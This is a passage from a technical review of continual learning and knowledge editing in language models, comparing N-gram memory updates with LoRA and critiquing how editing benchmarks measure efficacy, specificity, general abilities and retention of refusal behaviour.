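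In the memory layers described earlier, the model learns both the keys and the queries, so two differently worded phrases can map to the same slot if the model represents them similarly. An N-gram memory selects rows using only the exact tokens. "The Space Needle" and "that tower in Seattle" therefore map to different rows, and "of the" maps to the same rows whether it appears in a legal contract or a recipe.

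Unrelated n-grams can also share a row, which is called a collision. If the 16 hash functions divide the table equally, each has about 20 million rows, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion pairs. Using several hash functions reduces the harm, since pairs that collide under one function rarely collide under the others.

### Three places to store seven tasks

The seven tasks taught the model to inflect words. Given a dictionary form and a list of grammatical features, it had to produce the right form in Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian or Amharic. The model learned the languages in that order from 5,000 examples each, and the test words did not appear in training.

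Wu ran the whole sequence three times. In one run, Wu trained only the table rows that the model read for the current task's examples. In another, Wu trained a single rank-16 LoRA adapter across all the tasks. In the third, Wu trained a new adapter for each task and merged it into the model's weights before starting the next task.

All three runs used the same examples in the same order, with the same optimizer and peak learning rate, but the number of trained parameters differed. A task's table rows held between 8 and 24 million parameters, whereas a LoRA adapter had 2.79 billion, of which about 80 million acted on any one token.

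### When an input is exactly unchanged

Everything outside the table is frozen. As with a memory layer, the model's predictions for a text therefore stay exactly the same if none of its tokens reads a changed row, however large the changes are.

Few texts meet this condition unless they are very short. The seven tasks together changed 666,747 rows, or 0.21% of the table. Each token reads 16 rows, so a 100-token text involves 1,600 reads, and about three of them would land on a changed row through collisions alone. Each collision alters only one of a token's 16 rows, which probably does little harm.

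N-grams that tasks actually share are a bigger problem, because they can alter eight or all 16 rows at once. Training examples for all seven tasks have the same layout, including labels and line breaks, so each task rewrites the rows that earlier tasks used for that layout.

### Separating weight changes from shifting inputs

To compare the three runs, Wu splits the change in a layer's output into two parts. Let the rows of $K$ be the layer's input vectors for a fixed set of texts, so that its outputs are $Y = KW$. Between the end of task $i$ and the end of a later task $t$, the outputs change by

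$$\Delta Y = K_i\,\Delta W + \Delta K\,W_t$$

Here $K_i$ holds the keys after task $i$, $W_t$ holds the weights after task $t$, and $\Delta$ denotes the change between those two points. The first term is the effect of the weight change on the old keys. The second term arises because the keys also change whenever an earlier layer's output changes.

AlphaEdit's constraint covers only the first term. In the two-key example, its edit changed the weights from $(3, 0)$ to $(3, 1.25)$ and left the output for the preserved key $(1, 0)$ at 3. But if an edit to an earlier layer shifts that key to $(1, 0.2)$, the output becomes 3.25.

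LoRA produces both terms in every layer it adapts. Training the memory changes only the weights in its table, so in the layers above the memory the first term is zero and all the change comes from shifting keys.

The movement of these vectors is called representation drift, and Wu measures it as

$$r = \frac{\|K_{after} - K_{before}\|_F}{\|K_{before}\|_F}$$

If a single vector moved from $(3, 4)$ to $(3, 5)$, the drift would be 1/5, or 20%. The main measurements use the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model's final matrix turns it into scores for the next token. None of the three runs changed that matrix, so any change in the scores must come from drift.

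### Drift on mathematics and code

For general text, Wu used 128 mathematics problems and 64 programming problems and compared the vectors with those of the original model:

| What training changed | Mathematics, after 1 task | Mathematics, after 7 tasks | Code, after 1 task | Code, after 7 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory rows | 25% | 26% | 13% | 15% |
| One shared LoRA | 46% | 97% | 25% | 39% |
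| Fresh LoRA, merged each time | 45% | 64% | 25% | 35% |

The memory caused the least drift, and almost all of it came from the first task. With the shared LoRA, drift on mathematics more than doubled over the sequence. With merged LoRA, it rose to 76% after five tasks and then fell.

The changes that drift measures may be harmless or even useful, though. The original model solved 71 of the 128 mathematics problems. After all seven tasks, the model with updated memory solved 68, the one with shared LoRA 32, and the one with merged LoRA 94, despite its 64% drift. Much of this difference came from whether the model formatted its final answer so that the scoring program could read it. On code, all three versions solved at least as many problems as the original. The memory version solved every problem that the original had, while the shared and merged versions lost seven and six of those problems,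 respectively, but gained others.

### Why the memory's drift stayed flat

The later tasks moved the model's vectors, but their effects largely cancelled. On mathematics, the squared changes made by the seven tasks add up to 0.478 times the squared size of the original vectors. If those changes had been perpendicular to one another, the total drift would have been $\sqrt{0.478}$, or 69% of the original vectors' size. The actual drift was 26%, so the squared drift was only 15% of the sum of the squared changes. For the two LoRA runs, the squared drift was between 39% and 56% of the sum.

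A follow-up experiment in *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) suggests where the cancelling changes came from. Wu trained the same model on the same seven tasks, but left the table's pretrained rows unchanged and stored every change in a separate patch. This makes it possible to undo the changes to chosen rows and observe the effect.

All the mathematics prompts in that test end with "Solution:" and a line break, and every inflection example contains "Input:" and a line break. Both strings end in the same two tokens, so the final token of every mathematics prompt reads eight rows that every training example had written to. Undoing the changes to those eight rows reduced drift on mathematics from 188% to 3% at the second layer, and from 42% to 19% at the end of the network.

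The first experiment used the same examples, so the same rows are a likely cause of its flat drift too. The first task would move them, and later tasks, whose examples have the same layout, would mostly move them back and forth. If so, the flat drift is weak evidence about more varied training. Tasks in seven different formats would write to different common rows, and drift on general text might grow with each new format. The 26% figure also depends on where drift is measured. At four points inside the reference solutions, the memory's drift on mathematics was between 13% and 20%.

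### What the earlier tasks lost

The memory did worse on the tasks that the model was supposed to learn:

| Measure | Memory rows | Shared LoRA | Merged LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Sami, correct out of 64 right after training | 13 | 32 | 31 |
| Navajo, correct out of 64 right after training | 6 | 23 | 23 |
| Other five languages, right after training | 83% | 89% | 88% |
| All seven languages, at the end | 57% | 66% | 69% |
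| Average loss increase on earlier tasks | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.157 |
| Average drift on earlier tasks' inputs | 39% | 38% | 30% |

The last two rows compare the model at the end of the sequence with the model just after it learned each task. By either measure, the memory protected earlier tasks no better than the shared LoRA and much worse than merged LoRA.

The memory compares better on accuracy, which fell by an average of 7.3 percentage points on the first six tasks, compared with 11.7 for shared LoRA and 7.0 for merged LoRA. But the memory also had less accuracy to lose. In the follow-up, the model got 10 Northern Sami answers and 6 Navajo answers right before it had seen any examples of those languages, so training the table had taught it very little Northern Sami and apparently no Navajo.

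Drift on the earlier tasks' own inputs, unlike drift on mathematics and code, predicted which version would forget those tasks. The rank correlation was 0.85 across the 18 combinations of task and method. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' argument that forgetting should be predicted from changes on the old tasks. Wu also proves that the change in loss on a task is at most a constant times the drift on that task's inputs.

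The interference seems to come from a small number of shared rows. Each task shared between 1,277 and 4,911 rows with earlier tasks, out of at least 51,000. Random collisions would account for at most about 300 of these, so the great majority must be n-grams that the tasks have in common. Those rows hold the layout of the prompt, including the point just before the answer, and the model reads them for every example. By the ninth layer, the vectors for earlier tasks had drifted by 31%, compared with 4% for mathematics.

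### The check on Llama-3-8B

Wu had run an earlier version of the experiment on Llama-3-8B, which has no N-gram memory, so Wu added a much smaller table, filled with zeros, near the bottom of the network. As on Qwen, updating the table caused the least drift on general text, with an average of 6% over mathematics and code, compared with 30% for merged LoRA and 51% for shared LoRA. Updating the table probably caused less drift than on Qwen because the original model didn't rely on the new table.

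Loss on earlier tasks rose by 0.69 with the memory table, 0.89 with shared LoRA and 0.46 with merged LoRA. The table again protected earlier tasks less well than merged LoRA, but this time it did better than shared LoRA. The comparison with merged LoRA is unfair because merged LoRA was trained on all the available examples, and the other two on only 1,024 per task. The extra data may also explain why merged LoRA had a much higher final accuracy, 50% against 34% for each of the others.

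### Whether to write only into memory

Wu concludes that a model which learns continually should store new knowledge only in its memory table, with LoRA merging reserved for occasional, carefully tested consolidation. Wu reasons that updates never stop, so any damage to general ability that builds up with each one will eventually ruin the model, whereas better memory management might solve interference inside the memory. The developer can also easily reverse mistakes in a table by restoring the old rows.

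This hypothesis is sensible, but the experiment is weak support for such a general rule. It used one random seed, one order of tasks and only seven tasks, all of the same kind and in the same format. Taken alone, the results favour merged LoRA, which learned more, retained more and did not visibly harm mathematics or programming. The case for memory depends on what would happen after hundreds of updates, which the experiment did not test.

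The comparison also doesn't control for how much each method learned. The memory changed the model's behaviour on general text less than LoRA did, but it learned less too, perhaps partly because a learning rate that suits LoRA is too low for a memory table. At a higher rate, it might learn Navajo but also change the model's behaviour on general text more.

However, inflection may be an unusually hard test for this kind of memory. The model has to apply a rule to words it has never seen, but a table looked up by exact token sequences is better suited to facts about named entities.

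### Solving for shared rows together

Facts do fit much better. Cai, Wei and colleagues edited the N-gram memory of LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion parameters, nearly half of them in the memory. In Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, the method first finds how the memory's output must change for each wording of a fact, then computes changes to all the affected rows at once. Let $A_{pj}$ be 1 if wording $p$ reads n-gram $j$ and 0 otherwise, let $b_p$ be the change that wording $p$ needs, and let $u_j$ be the change to the row for n-gram $j$. EngramEdit minimises

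$$\sum_p\Big\|\sum_j A_{pj}u_j - b_p\Big\|^2 + \sum_j\lambda_j\|u_j\|^2$$

The penalty $\lambda_j$ is higher for shorter n-grams and those common in Wikipedia, because unrelated text is more likely to contain them.

Suppose two facts each use one memory row of their own and one row that they share. The first fact's output should rise by 1, and the second's should stay the same. Editing only the first fact, with equal penalties on its two rows, would change each row by 0.5 and so raise the second fact's output by 0.5. Solving for both facts together, with light penalties, changes the shared row by 0.33 and offsets this change in the second fact's own row. If the penalty on the shared row is eight times as high, that row changes by only 0.1.

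After 2,000 CounterFact edits with EngramEdit, efficacy was 99.5 and generalization was 97.0, while specificity fell from 86.8 to 85.2. A null-space editor for the same model's feedforward weights lowered specificity to 63.5. EngramEdit needs several wordings of each fact because the model can read memory rows for a paraphrase that the edit didn't change. Generalization was 75.0 with only the original prompt, and 72.8 when Cai and colleagues solved for each wording separately rather than together.

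Shared rows caused nearly all the remaining failures. After 5,000 edits, 433 facts shared an n-gram with another edited fact, and they accounted for 48 of the 49 failed edits. Each solve covers only the current batch of 100 edits, so a later batch can still change a row that an earlier fact depends on. EngramEdit stores its changes under the exact n-gram, so the sharing did not come from hash collisions.

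The same interference also affected facts that nobody had edited. After 2,000 edits, the model gave wrong answers to 567 of the 17,534 questions about neighbouring facts that it had originally answered correctly. In 80% of those cases, the model read rows changed for other edits but none changed for the edit the question was meant to test. Testing specificity after one edit at a time would miss these errors.

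*User as Engram* (2026) avoids part of the problem by giving each user a separate set of changed rows (about 88 KB), so one person's facts can't overwrite another's. Within one user's memory, facts still compete for rows, and beyond about 30 facts the method optimises them all together.

### Limiting how far a row can move

Joint solving works for a list of facts, but a model that learns from a stream of text has no such list. Wu's follow-up changes the rule for writing to a row instead. A small separate network, trained in advance on ordinary text, reads each new passage and proposes a target $v$ and a strength $\beta$ between 0 and 1 for every row the passage reads. If a row appears only once in the passage, its patch $\Delta$ becomes

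$$\Delta_{new} = (1-\beta)\Delta + \beta v$$

Repeated writes can't make a row grow without limit, because each write moves the patch only part of the way to its target, by a fraction equal to the strength. With a target of 4 and a strength of 0.5, a patch of 2 becomes 3, then 3.5, and never passes 4. Adam, by contrast, rescales every step, so a row can keep wandering even when the examples don't push it in a consistent direction.

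With the new rule, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 points on the seven languages, compared with 7.3 when Wu trained the rows by gradient descent. But the rule had stored almost nothing useful. Writing the examples lowered the number of correct answers by 12 out of 448, and the model could reproduce only 23% of the examples it had just been given.

A small prototype whose writing network had been trained on questions and answers retained all 16 of its first facts after a second round of writing, while gradient descent on the same table retained between two and four. After 16 rounds, though, the prototype could answer only 19 of 64 questions, and when a question was reworded it did no better than with an empty memory.

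The rule also increased drift on general text, to 42% on mathematics and 24% on code. It limits a row's patch to the size of the targets, but the size of the pretrained row doesn't limit those targets. The patches on the eight layout rows grew to between 4 and 10 times the length of the rows they modified.

Wu proposes capping the length of the patch to each row. If $T_j$ is the pretrained row and $c$ is a fixed limit, any patch longer than $c\|T_j\|$ would shrink to that length. For example, if $c$ is 0.5 and the pretrained row has length 2, a patch of length 8 would shrink to 1. The cap should reduce drift, but it might also remove useful changes. The changes to the eight rows had lowered the model's loss on mathematics from 0.904 to 0.846, and undoing them brought it back to 0.902. Wu hasn't tested whether a cap could keep some of that gain.

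Another proposal is to give the most heavily used rows several slots each and use the context to select which one to read. That would bring back some of the flexibility of a memory layer with learned lookup. Enlarging the table would reduce collisions but would not help much, because a colon followed by a line break would still be the same n-gram in every task.

### Capacity that the model can't use

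All rows also pass through the same matrices before they affect a prediction. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Writability and the Pathway*, added new N-gram memories to GPT-2 and wrote 50 invented facts into them. When they trained only the rows, the model completed all 50 training sentences, but when they asked for the same facts as questions, the right word appeared in 5% of the answers. Training the matrices as well raised this to 29%, though none of the answers matched exactly. Because those matrices process every row, changing them also affects inputs that read none of the rewritten rows. A penalty on changes to the memory's output reduced this effect but lowered the share of answers with the right word to 22%.

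A large table may still be a poor place to store new facts. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models that had learned to make almost no use of their N-gram memories. The larger model's memory had 1.8 billion parameters, yet deleting it changed the loss by less than 0.001. The paper attributes this partly to collisions, which had put common and rare n-grams in the same rows. Writing new facts to such a table would probably cause little interference, but the facts would also have little effect on the model's output.

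## Whether the usual tests detect the damage

Most scores for efficacy and specificity come from the probabilities a model gives to short answers, so the model never has to write a reply. An edited model can score well and still write bad answers to questions. It can also lose abilities that these scores don't measure.

### Scoring an answer the model didn't write

Suppose an edit is meant to change a model's answer about where Watts Humphrey works from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In ordinary use, the model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so if it starts with "Illinois", the whole answer is wrong.

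Many editing papers use teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer from the question and the correct preceding tokens. If the correct answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model would have started with "Illinois", the test program marks that token wrong and replaces it with "Massachusetts" before the model predicts the next one. "Institute", "of" and "Technology" are then easy to guess, whatever the question was. If each word is one token, the model scores 75% on a question it would have got wrong on its own.

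The program also stops at the length of the correct answer, here four tokens, so anything the model would have added after that doesn't count.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this inflates the results. They collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and kept those that each model got wrong, which left 10,467 for Llama-3-8B. Six editors then corrected one answer at a time, always starting from the original model, so no damage could build up. The researchers scored every edit in two ways:

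| | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the question alone | task instructions, then the question |
| Answer | teacher forcing | the model writes its own |
| End of the answer | length of the correct answer | where the model stops |
| Score | share of matching tokens | another language model judges it right or wrong |

The average success rate was 95.6% on the usual test and 38.9% on the realistic one. Success also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop.

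In a further experiment on 3,000 of the questions, Yang and colleagues varied the parts of the test separately. Each row of this table, for Llama-3-8B, adds one change to the row above (FT-M is a form of finetuning):

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| With task instructions | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
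| Model writes its own answer | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge replaces token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For every method except GRACE, scores fell most when the model had to decide when to stop. ROME lost 8 points when the model had to write its own answer and another 23 when it also had to decide where that answer ended. GRACE lost most of its score as soon as the prompt included instructions, as expected of a method that relies on recognising the edited prompt.

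Some of these failures contain the correct answer but present it badly. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times in a row. Another replied that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd", which is wrong. The 38.9% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often the model gives a good reply, but it probably understates how often the editor stored the fact.

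An edit that passes a short test can also fail when the model writes a longer answer. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested edits on a DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Edits could make the next token correct, but the model often returned to the old fact as it reasoned. After a sequence of ZsRE edits with AlphaEdit, 46.0% of the edits worked on this model, compared with 69.5% on an ordinary Llama model.

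Teacher forcing can hide damage as well as failed edits. Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in sequence, one at a time, and scored unrelated questions in both ways. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Edits, usual test | Edits, realistic test | Unrelated questions, usual test | Unrelated questions, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 92.5 | 22.9 | 12.7 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 3.4 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
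| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 36.8 | 2.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 52.6 | 7.2 | 74.3 | 10.4 |

By the usual test, WISE preserved about three-quarters of the unrelated answers. By the realistic one, it preserved a tenth.

### What specificity scores miss

Specificity also has problems, even before anyone edits the model. On ZsRE, it is usually the teacher-forced score against the dataset's answers to unrelated questions. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,000 of these questions on an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's own answer matched the dataset's for only about 33%. On those questions the teacher-forced score was 40.6%, and on the ones the model got wrong it was 37.6%.

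That gap of three points is very small. The score over all the questions is

$$0.33\times40.6 + 0.67\times37.6 \approx 38.6$$

If an edit made the model forget all of these facts that it knew, and those questions then scored like the rest, specificity would fall only from 38.6 to 37.6. Specificity is therefore close to useless for detecting forgetting.

This undermines some reassuring results. When Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B's specificity on ZsRE rose from 31.9 to 32.9, which they took as a sign that neighbouring knowledge was safe. On CounterFact, the same model's specificity fell by about 20 points. Qwen2.5-3B's ZsRE score rose from 37.2 to 46.3, which is hard to explain if the score measures what the model has kept.

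The CounterFact test is more sensitive, but it checks only whether the inserted answer has spread to neighbouring subjects, so it can miss other damage to facts about those subjects. Suppose a colleague of Humphrey's works at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The model passes if it still assigns that answer a higher probability than the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the answer that the edit inserted. It can therefore pass even if its most probable answer is now a bank.

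Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit, for example with the KL divergence at the end of the question. This needs no reference answers. When they changed the strength of an editor's penalty, their measures responded more clearly than the older scores. But a divergence counts improvements as damage. It also covers only the questions in the test, so it can't replace tests of other abilities.

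### General abilities after editing

In an early systematic study, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, made single CounterFact edits to several models and tested general abilities along the way. The results for Llama-2-7B show how quickly the methods of that time failed:

| Edits | ROME, MMLU | ROME, GSM8K | MEMIT, MMLU | MEMIT, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
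| 0 | 45.9 | 14.4 | 45.9 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 14.9 | 45.8 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 4.2 | 45.7 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 44.3 | 9.9 |
| 500 | – | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The MEMIT figures don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that editing harms all abilities about equally. After 100 edits, the model had lost about a third of its score in mathematics and almost nothing on MMLU, so anyone who tested only knowledge would have missed the damage. The MMLU scores of zero are far below the 25% that guessing would give, so the model had stopped giving usable answers. After 10,000 edits, the models Li and colleagues tested replied to everything with empty or random text.

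Some results in Li and colleagues' study are hard to believe. With GRACE, scores fell to zero on every test after 100 edits, although GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and Yang and colleagues found answers to unrelated questions fully intact after 1,000 edits. For MEND, the disagreement is reversed. Li and colleagues found general abilities unharmed after 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, while Yang and colleagues measured zero on both edited and unrelated questions. Different implementations or settings most likely explain these disagreements, which is a reason not to rely on any one group's ranking of editors.

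Ren and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and free-form answers. Average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 2.7 points with ROME and 8.4 with RECT after 10 edits, and was almost zero with both after 100. AlphaEdit left reasoning nearly unchanged after 100 edits. But by the end of the full ZsRE sequence, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct edited with AlphaEdit scored only 8.4 on unrelated questions. An editor can therefore preserve a model's reasoning while disturbing many of its facts, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

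The 8.4 makes the damage look worse than it is. Ren and colleagues define this score as agreement with the original model, so an unedited model should score 100. But their table gives the unedited DeepSeek model only 15.5, so the score must depend on reference answers that the model mostly didn't know. AlphaEdit scored 8.0 on that model, about half the unedited model's score.

The form of the new knowledge also matters. *ManiEdit* (2026) tests edits that insert passages of text instead of single facts. Two existing editors, AnyEdit and RECT, reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on three tests of language understanding to close to zero within 100 of these edits. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), MEMIT and AlphaEdit substantially reduced scores in mathematics, sentiment analysis and inference when they wrote thousands of facts at once.

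Editing can also make a model less fluent. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) shows text generated after 15,000 edits to Llama-3-8B or 5,000 to Qwen2.5-7B, and the text was often unreadable when the edits were made with older methods. However, the samples were selected, and all three of these papers introduce a competing method, so their authors had little reason to find the best settings for the older ones.

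### Real changes in the world, and the case for retrieval

CounterFact edits are false by design, and most tests use no more than a few thousand edits. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built a more realistic test called WikiBigEdit. They compared snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the changes into 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight batches. Further questions reword the changed facts (some in the voice of a pirate or a detective), combine two of them, or cover similar facts that had not changed.

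The editing methods failed within the first 10,000 updates to Llama-2-7B. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but by the end the model did no better on the new facts than it had before any updates.

Thede and colleagues compared these editors with three simpler approaches. The first is retrieval, which here adds the two most similar stored questions and their answers to the prompt. The second trains one LoRA adapter on batch after batch. The third merges the adapter after each batch, but moves the weights only a quarter of the way towards their newly trained values. For Llama-3-8B, the average scores over the eight batches were:

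| Method | New facts | Reworded | In another voice | Two facts combined | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.9 | 44.3 | 40.1 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| Retrieval | 99.2 | 86.2 | 74.6 | 49.7 | 56.3 |
| LoRA | 62.8 | 56.3 | 46.7 | 43.2 | 46.0 |
| LoRA with partial merging | 64.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 47.7 | 58.2 |

The score of 46.9 in the first row, before any update, probably includes credit for partly correct answers, since the paper counts 82% of the questions as unsolved by the models it studied. The gains over that row are more informative than the scores themselves.

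Retrieval scored highest on new facts by a wide margin, but took up to twice the computing time per answer. The score of 99.2 is inflated because the store contained the test questions word for word. The 86.2 on reworded questions is a better guide, and it is still 26 points above the best finetuning result. Retrieval also showed a form of forgetting, in that reworded questions about older facts more often brought back the wrong entries as the store filled up.

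Retrieval's clearest weakness was questions that combine two facts, such as who makes the product that podcasts are named after. The question doesn't mention the iPod, so a search for similar questions often misses the second fact, and only 10% of searches found both. The finetuned models did slightly worse on the same questions, so this weakness gives little reason to change the weights instead. A system that searched again after finding the first fact would probably do better, but Thede and colleagues didn't try that.

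Ren and colleagues reached a similar result with another retrieval method, SCR. After a sequence of ZsRE edits, the DeepSeek model with SCR correctly answered 90.0% of edited questions and 45.3% of questions that required using the new facts. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 46.0% and 7.6%.

There is little reason to change the weights if the new knowledge consists of separate facts, the question gives enough clues to find them, and the developer controls the prompt and can accept the extra delay. Changing the weights makes more sense for skills, for behaviour that no document states, and for models that must run without an external store.

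Thede and colleagues tested none of the newer editors that account for past edits, such as RLSEdit and BetaEdit, so their comparison doesn't show what these editors can do. Those methods still worked after 10,000 edits in other tests, but WikiBigEdit has 50 times as many.

### Refusals and other safety behaviour

An update with no harmful content might still make a model more willing to help with dangerous requests. Li and colleagues concluded that even a few dozen edits can compromise safety, but their evidence is thin. After 20 ROME edits, Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 30.2 to 29.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. It also fell from 51.8 to 48.7 on ToxiGen, where the model labels statements as toxic or harmless and guessing scores about 50. Neither test measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Many scores also improved after 100 edits, by which point several of the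 models were badly damaged.

*Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) has more direct evidence, from an edit that changed only the conversational style of LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The model's unsafe score on harmful requests doubled but stayed very low (0.02 to 0.04), and an automatic scorer's toxicity rating of its text doubled from 0.10 to 0.20. The score on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, hardly changed (0.92 to 0.91), though it had almost no room to get worse.

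It is unclear whether constrained or sparse updates preserve refusal behaviour better than ordinary updates. Suresh and Hariharan found that refusal behaviour broke down between 5,000 and 6,000 AlphaEdit edits, but they ran no other editor for comparison. Ikram and colleagues did not measure refusals when they tested CrispEdit, and neither did Lin and colleagues when they tested sparse memory finetuning.

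These defences may protect refusals only partly. The preserved keys usually come from Wikipedia, which has hardly any examples of refusals. TF-IDF would also do little to protect memory slots that a model reads mainly when it refuses, as with slots that hold rare facts. But the model would seldom read those slots while training on a batch of trivia, and the update would not change them when it didn't.

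A direct test would need few resources. Researchers could apply the same harmless updates with and without the constraint until both models have learned them equally well. They could count refusals before and after the updates, using both dangerous and harmless requests, as XSTest does. A second run could add examples of refusals to the preserved keys or the background text to see whether that helps.

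### What a fair comparison needs

Retention scores are comparable only between methods that have learned equally well. In the test of 1,000 edits, GRACE preserved every unrelated answer, but only 2.2% of its edits worked. The simplest remedy is to run each method at several strengths and compare how much the models forget when they score the same on the new material, with the model writing its own answers in both tests.

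Every method also needs its own settings. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT worked best when it made all 1,000 edits in a single batch, while FT-M worked best with one edit at a time, so any shared batch size would favour one of them. Thede and colleagues found that LoRA consistently did better at rank 4 than at rank 64, and that rank 64 broke one of their models completely. If they had tried only rank 64, finetuning would have looked much worse than it is.

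Percentage losses can reverse a ranking when the starting scores differ. Suppose that two models take a test of 100 questions before and after an update:

| | Before | After | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| Large model | 80 | 60 | 20 | 25% |

The small model did far worse by relative loss, but the large one forgot more than twice as many answers. Low scores are also noisy. If a model gets 10 of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of about 3 points, so a fall from 10 to 7 could easily be chance, even though a 30% loss sounds serious. The same caution applies to the drops of 89%, 71% and 11% in the trivia experiment. Papers should report the scores before and after as well as the percentage drop.

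A low starting score can also make a method look safe, because a test can reveal forgetting only if the unedited model scores clearly above chance. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT2-XL scored 21.0% on MMLU both before editing and after 1,000 MEMIT edits. This is below chance, so the model had no measurable knowledge to lose.

The held-out tests should cover a range of abilities, such as recall of neighbouring facts, reasoning, instruction following, open-ended writing and refusals. Some recent work has begun to test more broadly. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) scores unrelated facts with both teacher forcing and freely generated answers, and adds five benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and instruction following.

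Finally, the sequence of updates has to be about as long as the one the method would face in use, with tests along the way. On WikiBigEdit, plain LoRA fell behind LoRA with partial merging only after about 100,000 updates, so plain LoRA would have looked like the better method in a test that stopped at 10,000.
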